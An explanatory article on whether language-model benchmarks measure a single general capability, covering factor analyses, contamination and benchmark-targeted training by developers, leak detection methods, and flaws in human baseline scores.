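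In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. The equivalent for language models is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

One way to look for it is principal component analysis. Researchers put all the benchmarks on a common scale, then find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, or spread, between models. This sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. In the simplest case, where *p* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

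share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give a share of about 8%, and twelve with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair would give about 82%. A large share therefore mostly restates that the scores are highly correlated, and it doesn't explain why.

Factor analysis is similar but allows for each benchmark's peculiarities:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

A benchmark's loading shows how closely its scores follow the factor. The rest of the variance in its scores comes from whatever affects that benchmark alone, such as an odd answer format. Some studies report a factor's share of all the variance, and others report its share of the variance that benchmarks have in common, so their percentages aren't always comparable. Researchers usually keep only the factors that are larger than those found in a table of random numbers of the same size.

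### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that one number could describe each model's capability and estimated that number from published results. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, because few models take every test. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

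C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope, α, controls how sharply scores rise around that point. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The zero point is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues put it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, the set of pronoun puzzles.

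They estimated GPT-4's capability, as of March 2023, at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score σ(3 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−1.2), or 23%, and GPT-5 should score σ(3 × (2.65 − 2)) = σ(1.95), or 88%. The table adds an easier and a harder benchmark with the same slope.

| Invented benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
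|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 99.2% | 99.96% |
| Medium (D = 2) | 23% | 88% |
| Hard (D = 4) | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but it is obvious only on the medium benchmark. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the method can link easy benchmarks to hard ones and compare models that have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues also checked their capability estimates against time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, judged by how long they take people. The researchers fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models. When they tested the line on the rest, its predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). By their formula, GPT-5's time horizon should be about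 48 times GPT-4's.

Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the combined scale did. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had a negative R². Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had results for at most 13 models. These results support combining benchmarks rather than relying on a single one. They are weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and longer time horizons, whatever the reason.

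The method also can't prove that one number is enough, since it assumes this from the start. It predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, with an average R² of 0.81, but some models' scores differed from its predictions in consistent ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were aiming at different skills.

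Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and also publishes separate indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a math index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at math as a typical model with a general index of 160, but worse in other areas. Epoch AI warns that the index can overrate models whose developers have optimized for particular benchmarks.

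### How much one factor explains

Several recent studies looked for a general factor without assuming that one exists. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed ten widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve, including four meant to resemble paid work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied how the factor changed over time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tried to separate the factor from model size.

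| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% of common variance |

*Zhu counts the same model at different reasoning settings separately.*

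For comparison, Krakauer puts the typical share for *g* in people at 40–60%. The high figures for language models are less independent than they look, because Haznitrama et al. and Zhu both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models.

The number of factors is less certain than the size of the first one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in its data, but up to three were larger than chance would produce. Kearns describes two earlier studies that also disagreed about the factors. Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models and found separate factors for language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.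 The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests. Factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to develop such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has since weakened. The table shows the share of variance in scores that the first component explains for models released in each period, across tests of general knowledge, school math, competition math and programming.

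| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period.

Krakauer's explanation is that developers stopped building models in the same way. Up to early 2024 they mostly built larger networks and trained them on more text, so models differed mainly in scale. Then some developers started training models to reason at length, and others concentrated on coding, tool use or networks with specialized parts. Training a model to reason at length may improve its competition math more than its factual recall, so a single ranking of models fits all the tests less well.

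This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With seven models and five tests, even random numbers can produce a first component whose share is as high as about 58%. In the periods Krakauer could test, no second factor was larger than chance would produce, and the latest period had only four models, too few to test. Saturation could also lower the correlations, because once the best models all score near a test's maximum, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise. When Krakauer instead kept the old models and added new ones one at a time, the first component's share on the four tests stayed above 90%.

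Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer read this as a sign that models improve at one skill at the expense of another. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and if one is high, others have to be low. With five benchmarks of similar spread, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25.

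### Benchmarks that imitate paid work

A company choosing a model may care more about office work than exam questions, so Zhu asked whether four economic benchmarks measure anything that general test scores don't. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, τ³-Banking covers multi-step banking procedures, and τ²-Bench covers tasks that need software tools. The other eight benchmarks cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions.

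Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the results. One test was whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. Benchmark scores might rise together just because newer models are better at everything, so Zhu first subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict. Only one factor was then larger than chance would produce, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

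They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors. But the group is not specifically economic, because two benchmarks that Zhu had classed as academic also had high loadings on the same factor. One was Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to Terminal-Bench v2.1, and the other was a knowledge test.

In the other test, Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven benchmarks, first using each model's average score on those eleven and then using three factors. The average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. The three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. They predicted better on all four benchmarks, though the difference for τ²-Bench could have been chance.

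By this test, one number was not enough. The two tests give different results because they set different standards. Researchers keep a second factor only if it accounts for a lot of shared variance, especially with only 96 rows of data, while a small but consistent improvement is enough to pass the predictive test. Zhu concluded that anyone who says a benchmark measures something distinct should say which test it passed, and recommended running both.

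Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, by a slightly larger margin, so the predictive result does not show that economic benchmarks are special. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the test can't show whether academic scores alone would have been enough to predict it. The result also depended on the prediction method. Three factors predicted better than the simple average with two kinds of linear regression, but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate here.

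Zhu also tested how much of the general factor reflects release date. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 that Zhu had required in advance, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed. The 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, which is too wide to show whether the hypothesis is true. When Zhu kept only one setting of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

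### Model size and the general factor

Scores on different benchmarks could be correlated across models without measuring one general ability, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because both improve with age. That correlation wouldn't show that one ability underlies both, or that sprint training improves vocabulary.

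Kearns tested this using open models' scores on 19 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so model size explained some of the original correlation, but most of it remained.

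Kearns also built a new statistical model in which a language model's size affects several capabilities and scores follow S-curves. It produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, instead of one factor with 72%. The largest covered tasks like counting and simple parsing, the next covered sarcasm and common-sense judgments, and the third covered tasks where a language model must track changes over several steps. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been a proxy for size.

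Another of Kearns's results makes that conclusion doubtful. A version with S-curves but no information about size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The S-curves, not the size term, must therefore have broken up the dominant factor. The three new factors also all correlated with size, and the method allowed them to correlate with one another, so a general ability could still explain them. Kearns's model predicted 12 of the 19 tasks, when hidden, better than principal components did, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

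Parameter count is also only a rough measure of what developers put into a model. RoBERTa beat BERT with a similar design and better training, and differences in training could explain some of the correlation that remained after Kearns adjusted for size. Training on much the same web text could also give models similar strengths. But size is partly a cause of ability, so if larger models really are better at most things, adjusting for size removes some of the general ability that the benchmarks were supposed to detect.

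### A second component linked to coding

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video, games and computer use. The first component captured only about half the variance. The second, "Claudiness", was barely larger than chance would produce, but it had a recognizable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and at long tasks but worse than expected at vision and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

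This matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding. It suggests that a developer can improve a model in one area without equal gains elsewhere, although the component is too weak to show how large the difference can be.

*DEPART* (2026), a study of tests in several languages, found that models' strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks were much larger in reasoning than in language understanding. On language-understanding benchmarks, models' overall scores typically differed from the average by about 15 points, and a model that was strong on one test tended to be strong on another. On reasoning benchmarks, which tested math, common sense and understanding of pronouns, overall scores differed from the average by only about 6 points, while a typical model's strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks changed its scores by about 12.

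### Whether developers can raise one score alone

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. However, hill-climbing would bring general gains in the deep world, while in the contingent world it could raise one score and leave the rest unchanged.

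AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while GPT-3 improved at dozens of language tasks without being trained specifically for any of them. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

Most developers try to improve many skills at once, so the correlations between their models' benchmark scores can't show what would happen if a developer worked on a single benchmark.

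To tell the two possibilities apart, Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that they haven't seen in training and checking whether their scores follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined results correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, visual puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which also uses visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both. With so few models, the true figures could be very different. If larger samples confirm these correlations, a developer could raise the usual benchmark average a long way without making a model much better at visual reasoning.

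## How much of a score comes from training toward the test?

Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether a developer has prepared a model for a particular test. Researchers instead look for such preparation by searching the training data for test questions, checking whether the model can recite them, or changing the questions and seeing how far its score falls.

A model can be trained toward a test in two ways. Contamination means the training data includes the benchmark's own test items. Benchmark-targeted training, which critics call benchmaxxing, uses material that resembles those items but doesn't include them. For example, one question in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. A contaminated model was trained on this question, perhaps with its answer.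 Benchmark-targeted training may instead use thousands of similar problems about bakers and beekeepers.

Contamination can be accidental, because people copy popular benchmarks across the web. Targeted training is usually deliberate, but its effect is harder to judge because practice on similar problems may also teach a model some real arithmetic.

### The overlap check in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues expected that training text drawn from so much of the web would include some of the test material. Before training GPT-3, they tried to find and delete any text that overlapped with their benchmarks. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, which left many overlaps in place. By the time they noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much.

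The GPT-3 paper estimated how much overlap between the training text and the benchmarks had raised the model's scores. It flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 13 words but fewer on benchmarks with short items, and treated the rest as a "clean" subset. If GPT-3 had been remembering answers, it should have done worse on the clean subset than on the whole benchmark.

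The method flagged more than half the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. On LAMBADA, which had many real overlaps, the clean score was within half a point of the full one. Two results worried the researchers enough to mark them with an asterisk:

- On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, they flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. The researchers therefore suspected that the flagged questions were just easier, but couldn't prove it.
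- On the Winograd pronoun puzzles, the score fell by 2.6% on the clean subset. The training data contained 132 of the puzzles, though in a different format.

They also left out results on five older tests because the training data contained almost all of their text.

The check could exaggerate contamination. It flagged over 90% of the items on three reading comprehension benchmarks, but in every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained only the passage, not the questions and answers. The check could also miss reworded questions, because it searched for identical words. Still, it is fair evidence that memorized answers added no more than a few points to most of GPT-3's scores.

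### Base models that recite test questions

Researchers can also test for contamination without seeing the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a test of four public base models, from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few-shot prompt and let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. Some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers.

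The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer. On programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just any working code. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of test items that leaked for six of the benchmarks.

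| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
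| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, with solutions and the original's misspelling of "example". It is hard to see how it could do this without having trained on the test set. The results don't show whether Baidu included the test set on purpose or picked up a copy from the web.

The results also don't establish the acceleration in the paper's title, at least for base models, because the researchers tested only one model from each developer and no older generation. The tests showed a large gap between developers but couldn't measure change over time.

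All four models also wrote out about 13% or 14% of WinoGrande, but this is weak evidence of a leak. WinoGrande's puzzles come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one puzzle can often produce the other.

### Scores without the leaked items

To estimate how much the leaks mattered, the researchers recalculated each score and gave no credit for leaked items:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items that did not leak / all items

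The table shows each model's average over the 20 benchmarks.

| | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The Anti-Hack score is a lower bound, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. If the search found every leak, the score a model would have earned without them lies between its Anti-Hack score and its original one. For ERNIE, this range runs from about 69 to 85 and includes the original averages of all three rivals. ERNIE's original lead is therefore no longer good evidence that it is the strongest of the four, though its fall from first place to last doesn't prove that it is the weakest.

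Brown and colleagues' method would have given ERNIE a much higher score, because it measures accuracy only on items that did not leak. That accuracy is ERNIE's Anti-Hack score divided by the share of items that did not leak.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items that did not leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
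| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

By this measure, the leaks made almost no difference to scores on HumanEval or OpenBookQA and added about five points on GSM8K. But the remaining items probably leaked too. Only six of HumanEval's 164 problems are left, and a model that can reproduce the other 158 was very likely trained on those six as well.

The strict matching rule misses other leaks too. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised solutions. The researchers counted only 6.1% of it as leaked from ERNIE, probably because ERNIE had memorized the original solutions. The Anti-Hack score can therefore be too high, because it gives ERNIE credit on HumanEval+ for problems that it could recite on HumanEval.

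A more precise correction would estimate how much seeing an item helps a model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers deliberately add a random selection of test items to the training data. Because the items are chosen at random, researchers can separate the effect of seeing an item from its difficulty. In simulations, the corrected scores were much closer to the true scores than the uncorrected ones were. However, the simulations covered only exact copies of test items. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, which a developer that has hidden a leak is unlikely to give.

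### Practice material that resembles the test

Searching for copied questions can't detect benchmark-targeted training, because there is nothing to match. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, studied its effects in controlled experiments. They trained models of several sizes, some with benchmark-like synthetic data (practice material generated by AI) and some with the test set itself. They then compared each model's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on other questions that required the same ability. Their Inflation Score measures how much the added training data widened the gap:

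Inflation Score = gap with the added data − gap without it

where the gap is accuracy on the benchmark minus accuracy on the other questions. Suppose that a model scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the other questions. After training on benchmark-like problems, it scores 70% and 55%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so 13 of the 20 points gained on the benchmark are inflation. The other 7 points are improvement that carried over to the other questions.

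Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data that resembles a benchmark can inflate a score as much as training on the test set. A developer could therefore remove every copy of a benchmark from its training data, truthfully say so, and still publish a badly inflated score.

They also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. For example, the duck problem might become one about a plant that makes 16 valves a day, scraps three, keeps four for repairs and sells the rest for $2 each. The calculation is the same, so a model that has learned to reason through such problems should do about as well. The models with benchmark-targeted training did much worse, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to GSM8K.

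The usual way to find training material that resembles a test is to convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for close matches. Thankaraj and colleagues got better results, though still with some mistakes, by comparing gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's weights. If a practice problem and a test question would push the weights in nearly the same direction, training on one is much like training on the other.

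An audit of 46 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, found similar patterns. The audit is weaker evidence than the experiments because outsiders rarely know exactly what such models were trained on.

### Altered coding tasks

Lo and Lo (2026) made a similar comparison for programming with a benchmark called MaxxBench. They started with DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI notes that these tasks are original and have never been added to the public projects they are based on, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. Many coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own, scored much lower on the altered tasks. *Benchleaking* repeated the comparison with two models.

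| | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 18% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 19% |

With four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one, chance is unlikely to explain falls this large, but it could easily explain the difference between the two falls.

The altered tasks may be harder because each new requirement gives an agent another way to fail. If the models ignored the change in 18% or 19% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, that alone would explain the results, even if neither developer had trained toward DeepSWE. Ignoring a request for lowercase filenames would still be a fault, but it would show unreliability rather than score-chasing.

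The replication can't separate the effect of targeted training from that of harder tasks, because it didn't include a model finished before DeepSWE existed. If such a model lost a similar share of its successes, the likely explanation would be that the altered tasks are harder. If it lost much less, targeted training would better explain the newer models' drops.

A small fall wouldn't clear a model either, because practice on tasks like DeepSWE's could also help with lightly altered versions of them.

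### Hidden rules that a model recalls

Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found more specific evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Franzen (2026) had reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above several rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on an index that combines benchmark results.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark that Zhu used, grades agents with hidden tests. In 23.3% of K3.1's attempts, its output included rules that appeared only in those tests, presented as part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule. According to Franzen, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the model probably learned the hidden rules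 during that later training.

*Benchleaking* also repeated this study and found a smaller difference. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1. When the models were then prompted to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included a hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

Some of these cases may be good guesses. In one task, which was to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Choral writing has conventional ranges, so the model could have learned them from music textbooks. An automatic judge also decided which statements matched a hidden rule. K3's six cases give some idea of how often a guess looks like recall. But guessing doesn't easily explain why K3.1 Pro had 34 such cases, or why K3.1 kept following a rule after the task contradicted it.

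These counts are good evidence that K3.1 Pro had been exposed to the tests, but they don't show how many points this added to its score. A recalled rule may have helped on one task, which was about measuring radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction, then rejected it because of a ban that its instructions did not contain. Its final answer was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

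Contamination can also lead a benchmark's creator to abandon it. OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard part of model announcements. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after finding that test material had leaked into training data and that some of the tests were flawed. OpenAI discussed contamination in its own GPT-5.2 as well as in models from Anthropic and Google, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

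### Looking for gaming across many benchmarks

If developers often trained toward individual benchmarks, a comparison across many benchmarks should show models scoring higher on the ones they were trained for than their other results suggest. Ho and colleagues estimated a single capability level for each model and used it to predict the model's scores.

Ho and colleagues' results show no sign of widespread gaming of this kind. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. The exceptions they highlight look more like specialization in a whole area, such as coding, than preparation for a single benchmark.

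However, this comparison could easily miss gaming. Even on the benchmarks with the most data, the predictions left about 19% of the variation unexplained. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical prediction error is about 11 points (25 × √0.19). A model could gain 13 points from targeted training, as much as DeepSeek's model lost on MaxxBench, without standing out much from ordinary errors.

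The method also can't detect gaming that affects many scores at once. Suppose a model's true capability is 1.60 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which corresponds to 23% on one benchmark. If its developer trains toward every benchmark and raises all the model's scores to the levels expected at 1.80, this score rises to 35%. The method will then estimate the model's capability at 1.80 and predict 35%, so the score won't look unusual. If every developer trains toward the same benchmark, the method will underestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

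Ho and colleagues' choice of data also makes gaming harder to find. They avoided models that developers had heavily optimized for a particular benchmark, such as the many systems built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, because the capability estimates for these models could be misleading. This is sensible for measuring general progress, but it removes some of the clearest examples of training toward a test. Their data end in 2025, before the release of ERNIE-5.5-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

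These findings are compatible with the evidence of leaks, because a few models can have badly inflated scores on a few benchmarks while the overall ranking of 179 models stays roughly right. The Anti-Hack results are consistent with this, since the adjustment lowered the average score by less than two points for two of the four models and by nearly 17 for another.

### How many tasks a developer must target

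A ranking that combines many tasks should be harder to manipulate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to rank its model first. They treated the ranking as an election in which each task is a voter and each model a candidate, so training on a task's data is like bribing one voter to rank a candidate first.

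The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the tasks. Many leaderboards use a plain average of the scores. Others use the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. For each model on two leaderboards, Gordienko and colleagues found the smallest number of tasks that would lift it to first place. The table shows the medians.

| | Models | Tasks | Tasks to target, plain average | Tasks to target, mean win rate |
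|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 22 |

A simple example shows why a plain average is easier to manipulate. Suppose that a leaderboard has ten tasks and 101 models. The leader scores 80% on every task and beats 95 of its 100 rivals, while another model scores 60% and beats 50. If the second model's developer can raise its score to 100% on any task it trains on, six tasks are enough to give it the higher average:

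(6 × 100 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 84

A model trained toward six of the tasks would have a mean win rate of only 80%, because beating a rival by 20 points counts no more than beating it by one. It would have to be trained toward nine to overtake the leader. The drawback is that the mean win rate also ignores the size of improvements that don't come from training toward the test.

Finding the smallest set of tasks to target under the mean win rate is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues still calculated the minimum number of tasks for both of these leaderboards.

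The medians also make manipulation look harder than it is for the developers most likely to try it. Most of the 4,507 models on the BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard start far from the top, but a model just behind the leader may need to improve on only one or two tasks when the ranking uses a plain average. The analysis also assumes that training on one task doesn't change the scores on the others. If the tasks are closely related, training on one may raise several scores, and the developer could reach first place by training on fewer tasks.

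### Reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much it helps to keep a benchmark's training and test sets separate in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. Their Oracle Performance Gap is the difference in test scores between a model trained on the benchmark's test set and one trained on its training set. If the first scores 80% and the second 78%, the gap is two points.

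The gap between scores on seen and unseen questions was very small. This is normally a good sign, because a model that does well on questions it hasn't seen has learned more than a list of answers. But Linzen's objection to drawing both sets from the same source applies here too, since the model may have learned only that source's quirks.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested the models on problems of varying type and difficulty, and in counterfactual scenarios, which change the usual facts. Models with high benchmark scores struggled on these tests. The benchmark scores would not have revealed these weaknesses even if developers had followed every rule about keeping the test set separate.

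## Do higher scores mean better work outside the benchmark?

A model can score high on a test without being trained for it and still do poor work for a customer. People argued about this in the comments on Finnveden's 2020 post, which projected when larger models would match people on the GPT-3 benchmarks. A natural language processing researcher who had worked on GLUE replied that matching the human score on SuperGLUE is a much weaker achievement than being able to do what a person does.

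### The noise ceiling

The people who label benchmark items usually work alone, with no practical purpose to guide them. They interpret ambiguous items differently and choose different answers. The researcher pointed out that these disagreements look like random error in the final score, so a model that recognizes both interpretations gets no more credit than one that guesses.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions. Careful readers agree on 80 of them. The other 20 are ambiguous enough that readers split evenly, and the answer key records one labeler's choice. A new reader will get the 80 clear questions right and about 10 of the others, scoring about 90%. So will a model that answers the clear questions correctly and guesses on the rest, and so will a model with a perfect grasp of English. This 90% is the noise ceiling, the score above which errors and disagreements in the answer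 key hide real differences between models.

A model can still score higher than this. If the labeler tended to say "yes" when unsure, the answer key might have "yes" for 14 of the 20 ambiguous questions. A model that learns to answer "yes" to ambiguous questions would score 94%, beating people without understanding the questions any better.

The researcher therefore thought that when a model matched the human score on SuperGLUE, it mainly showed that the people had been unreliable. Something similar had happened with the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper sentences marked up for grammar. Programs now make fewer mistakes on it than the annotators probably did, but this didn't give them a general grasp of grammar.

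Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could ask would be much harder, but thought this was the wrong standard. People and models work so differently that each will be better at some things, so by the time models are better at everything, they will be far better at most things. Computers beat people at chess in the 1990s, but for at least 20 years afterwards a person and a computer together could do better than a computer alone. Anyone who waited for computers to be better in every position would have recognized their success decades too late.

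Finnveden also thought benchmark makers choose unusually hard and ambiguous questions, so 90% on a benchmark might mean 99% in ordinary use. The researcher thought most benchmarks were easier than real work, or left out most of it. For example, people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, but a reporter also has to decide what is newsworthy, find sources and judge which of them to trust. Finnveden makes a good argument about when models become broadly capable, but it doesn't show that a model that matches the human score on SuperGLUE is ready for a particular job.

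### Faults in the human scores

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how benchmark makers had measured human performance. By then, humans ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and the best systems outscored them on six of the benchmark's ten parts, two of which are diagnostic sets.

People and systems answered different sets of questions on almost every task. Systems answered all the questions, while people often answered a random sample of 100. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the sample was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%, but with 100 questions the human score has a margin of error of about six points, so the system's lead could be due to chance.

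The human scores weren't comparable with one another either. On most tasks, several people voted on each answer, which usually gives a better result than one person working alone. On WiC, the test of word meanings, the human score was an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and badly paid workers may not have tried hard.

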